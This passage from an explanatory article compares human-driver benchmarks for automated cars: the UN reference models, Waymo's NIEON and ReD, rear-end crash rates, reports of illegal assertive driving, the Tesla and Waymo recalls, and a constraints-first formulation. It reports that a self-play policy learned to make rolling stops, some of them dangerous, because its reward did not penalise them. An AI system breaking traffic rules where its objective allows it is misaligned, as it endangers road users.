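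| | Competent and careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Usual timing against the human driver | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and the first model failed in 3 of those 24. All three involved a car moving sideways fast. With so few events, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, but the lateness is statistically clear.

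Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was average or somewhat riskier than average. A careful driver should therefore brake a little earlier than the volunteers did, which makes the first model's late braking a more serious fault and justifies some of the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking. Some of that braking was still too early. In five events the Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than two seconds before the person did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

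The late model can classify a crash as unpreventable even though ordinary people avoided it, which can lead to the approval of an unsafe system. With the early model, a system can fail because of a crash that no attentive person could have prevented.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo (2022) describes its own benchmark, NIEON, as an ideal human driver who is non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. Its response time depends on how the situation develops, unlike the fixed delay in the first UN model, and Waymo fit it to real crashes and near-crashes.

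Scanlon and colleagues (2026) compared this model with Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts, all based on fatal crashes that happened in Chandler over ten years. Another road user started the conflict in every case. The results first appeared in a 2022 version of the paper, so they describe older software.

The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made five of the others less severe and did not help in one. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software. A lead of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury result is stronger because the software did better in every simulated event. But the sample is small, and Waymo employees built the benchmark and ran the comparison.

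NIEON also tests only the last moments before a possible collision. It starts each conflict at the speed and position Waymo's software had set, so that the comparison isolates braking and steering. If the software had been speeding, the benchmark would have been speeding too. A good result therefore doesn't show whether the car drives like a careful person before a conflict begins.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology and calls a careful, competent human benchmark. ReD uses active inference, a theory in which a driver constantly predicts what will happen and acts to bring about expected, safe outcomes. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the Delft research. A test like Olleja's,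 run by people outside the company, would be a good check on ReD.

### Does unexpected caution cause crashes?

A common argument for matching human driving is that a car which drives more cautiously than people expect gets hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind the 68% figure, allows a rough check. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

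The same figures show why the argument sounds right. Waymo's total crash rate is 68% lower than human drivers', but its rate of being struck from behind is only 40% lower, so these crashes make up almost twice as large a share of its total. Someone reading the incident reports would see many rear-end collisions, even though they happen less often per mile than with human drivers. Some of these crashes may still have come from needless braking, and a car with the same reactions but more ordinary habits might do better still.

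Departures from human habit also differ in how much they surprise people. If a car does 30 mph on a road where others do 33, a driver 30 metres behind has 22 seconds to respond. If the same car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s² for no visible reason, a driver one second behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to brake at 5.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Scanlon and colleagues make the related point that the drivers who start the fewest conflicts are those who behave as others expect.

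Human driving habits, such as driving slightly too fast, carry risks. If a driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 mph stops in 33 metres, while one travelling at 33 mph is still moving at 18 mph after the same distance.

Caution can also block traffic without causing a crash. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, says that overly passive cars are disruptive. He says the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" and had to do so to expand in San Francisco.

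### Rule-breaking on real roads

A car can drive assertively without breaking any rule, for example by taking a six-second gap instead of waiting for a nine-second one. But the reports from late 2025 mix assertive driving with illegal driving. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) relays accounts of illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign without halting. Waymo confirmed the more assertive style, but that does not confirm that it programmed any of the offences. The accounts are anecdotes, with no rate per mile to compare with earlier software or with human drivers.

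Tesla's driver-assistance software had a setting that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive this way, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes as a result. But in February 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the setting by software update. According to the recall notice, failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash.

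A policy can learn to make rolling stops without any human data. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations by their self-play policy, whose reward did not penalise them. In 62% of cases, the car had no other vehicle to respond to. In 24%, it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created danger. A strict rule guards against cases where the driver wrongly judges a rolling stop to be safe.

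Passing a stopped school bus leaves much less room for judgement. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 over software that could let its cars do so, and told NHTSA that it had finished the fix on 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny, which read the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The query will examine what caused the later incidents and is not a finding of fault. Some human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but an error in software shared by a fleet can recur in thousands of cars.

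### Constraints first, fidelity second

These cases suggest an order of priority. The developer first rules out unsafe and illegal behaviour, then matches people as closely as possible with what is left:

minimise *D*(*q*, *p*) subject to *q*(unsafe or illegal) ≤ *δ*

Here *p* is human driving, *q* is the policy, *D* is a divergence and *δ* is a small tolerance. Sisask and colleagues propose a similar approach for their own policy, using explicit reward terms for traffic rules and human data for behaviour that is hard to specify. The expectations in the British draft also begin with obeying traffic law, including speed limits, and later include behaving in ways that other road users can understand.

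If speeds on an open road with a 30 mph limit are normally distributed with a mean of 33 mph and a standard deviation of 4 mph, about 77% of drivers exceed the limit. Test traffic should speed as often, so that the car under test meets drivers who follow closely and overtake. The deployed car should stay within the limit, as the constraint requires when *δ* is zero.

Only the legal constraint, not safety, rules out the higher speed. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from 33 mph in 23 metres, ten metres less than the human driver needed from 30 mph.

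The constraint does not fix how fast the car should go below the limit. That depends on the divergence:

| Divergence minimised | Resulting behaviour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | copies the 23% of drivers who obey the limit | 27.7 mph |
| Wasserstein distance | moves each speeding driver's speed down to 30 | 29.5 mph |
| Forward KL | none, because every law-abiding policy scores infinity | – |

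The Wasserstein result is better here. Some of the people driving well below the limit are probably looking for a turning or a parking space, and a car doing neither has no reason to copy them. Forward KL, which most of the self-play methods use, is usable only if the developer first removes the speeding drivers from the human data.

The formula also doesn't determine whether a car on the same road should pull over for a queue behind it, or how it should respond to a driver who follows too closely. Human data can help with the first question, but it includes few drivers with a queue behind them because most were speeding.

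A speed limit is an unusually easy rule to write down. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, so a policy has to learn much of the rule for yielding from people. Safety is also hard to state as a strict limit, because every moving car has some chance of a crash. The British Act allows for some risk too, since it requires only that the risk of a traffic infraction be acceptably low.

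Rules can also conflict. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid centre line, a car that may never cross the line waits behind it indefinitely, while human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round. The developer has to decide in advance which rules the car may break, and which other rules or goals justify breaking them.
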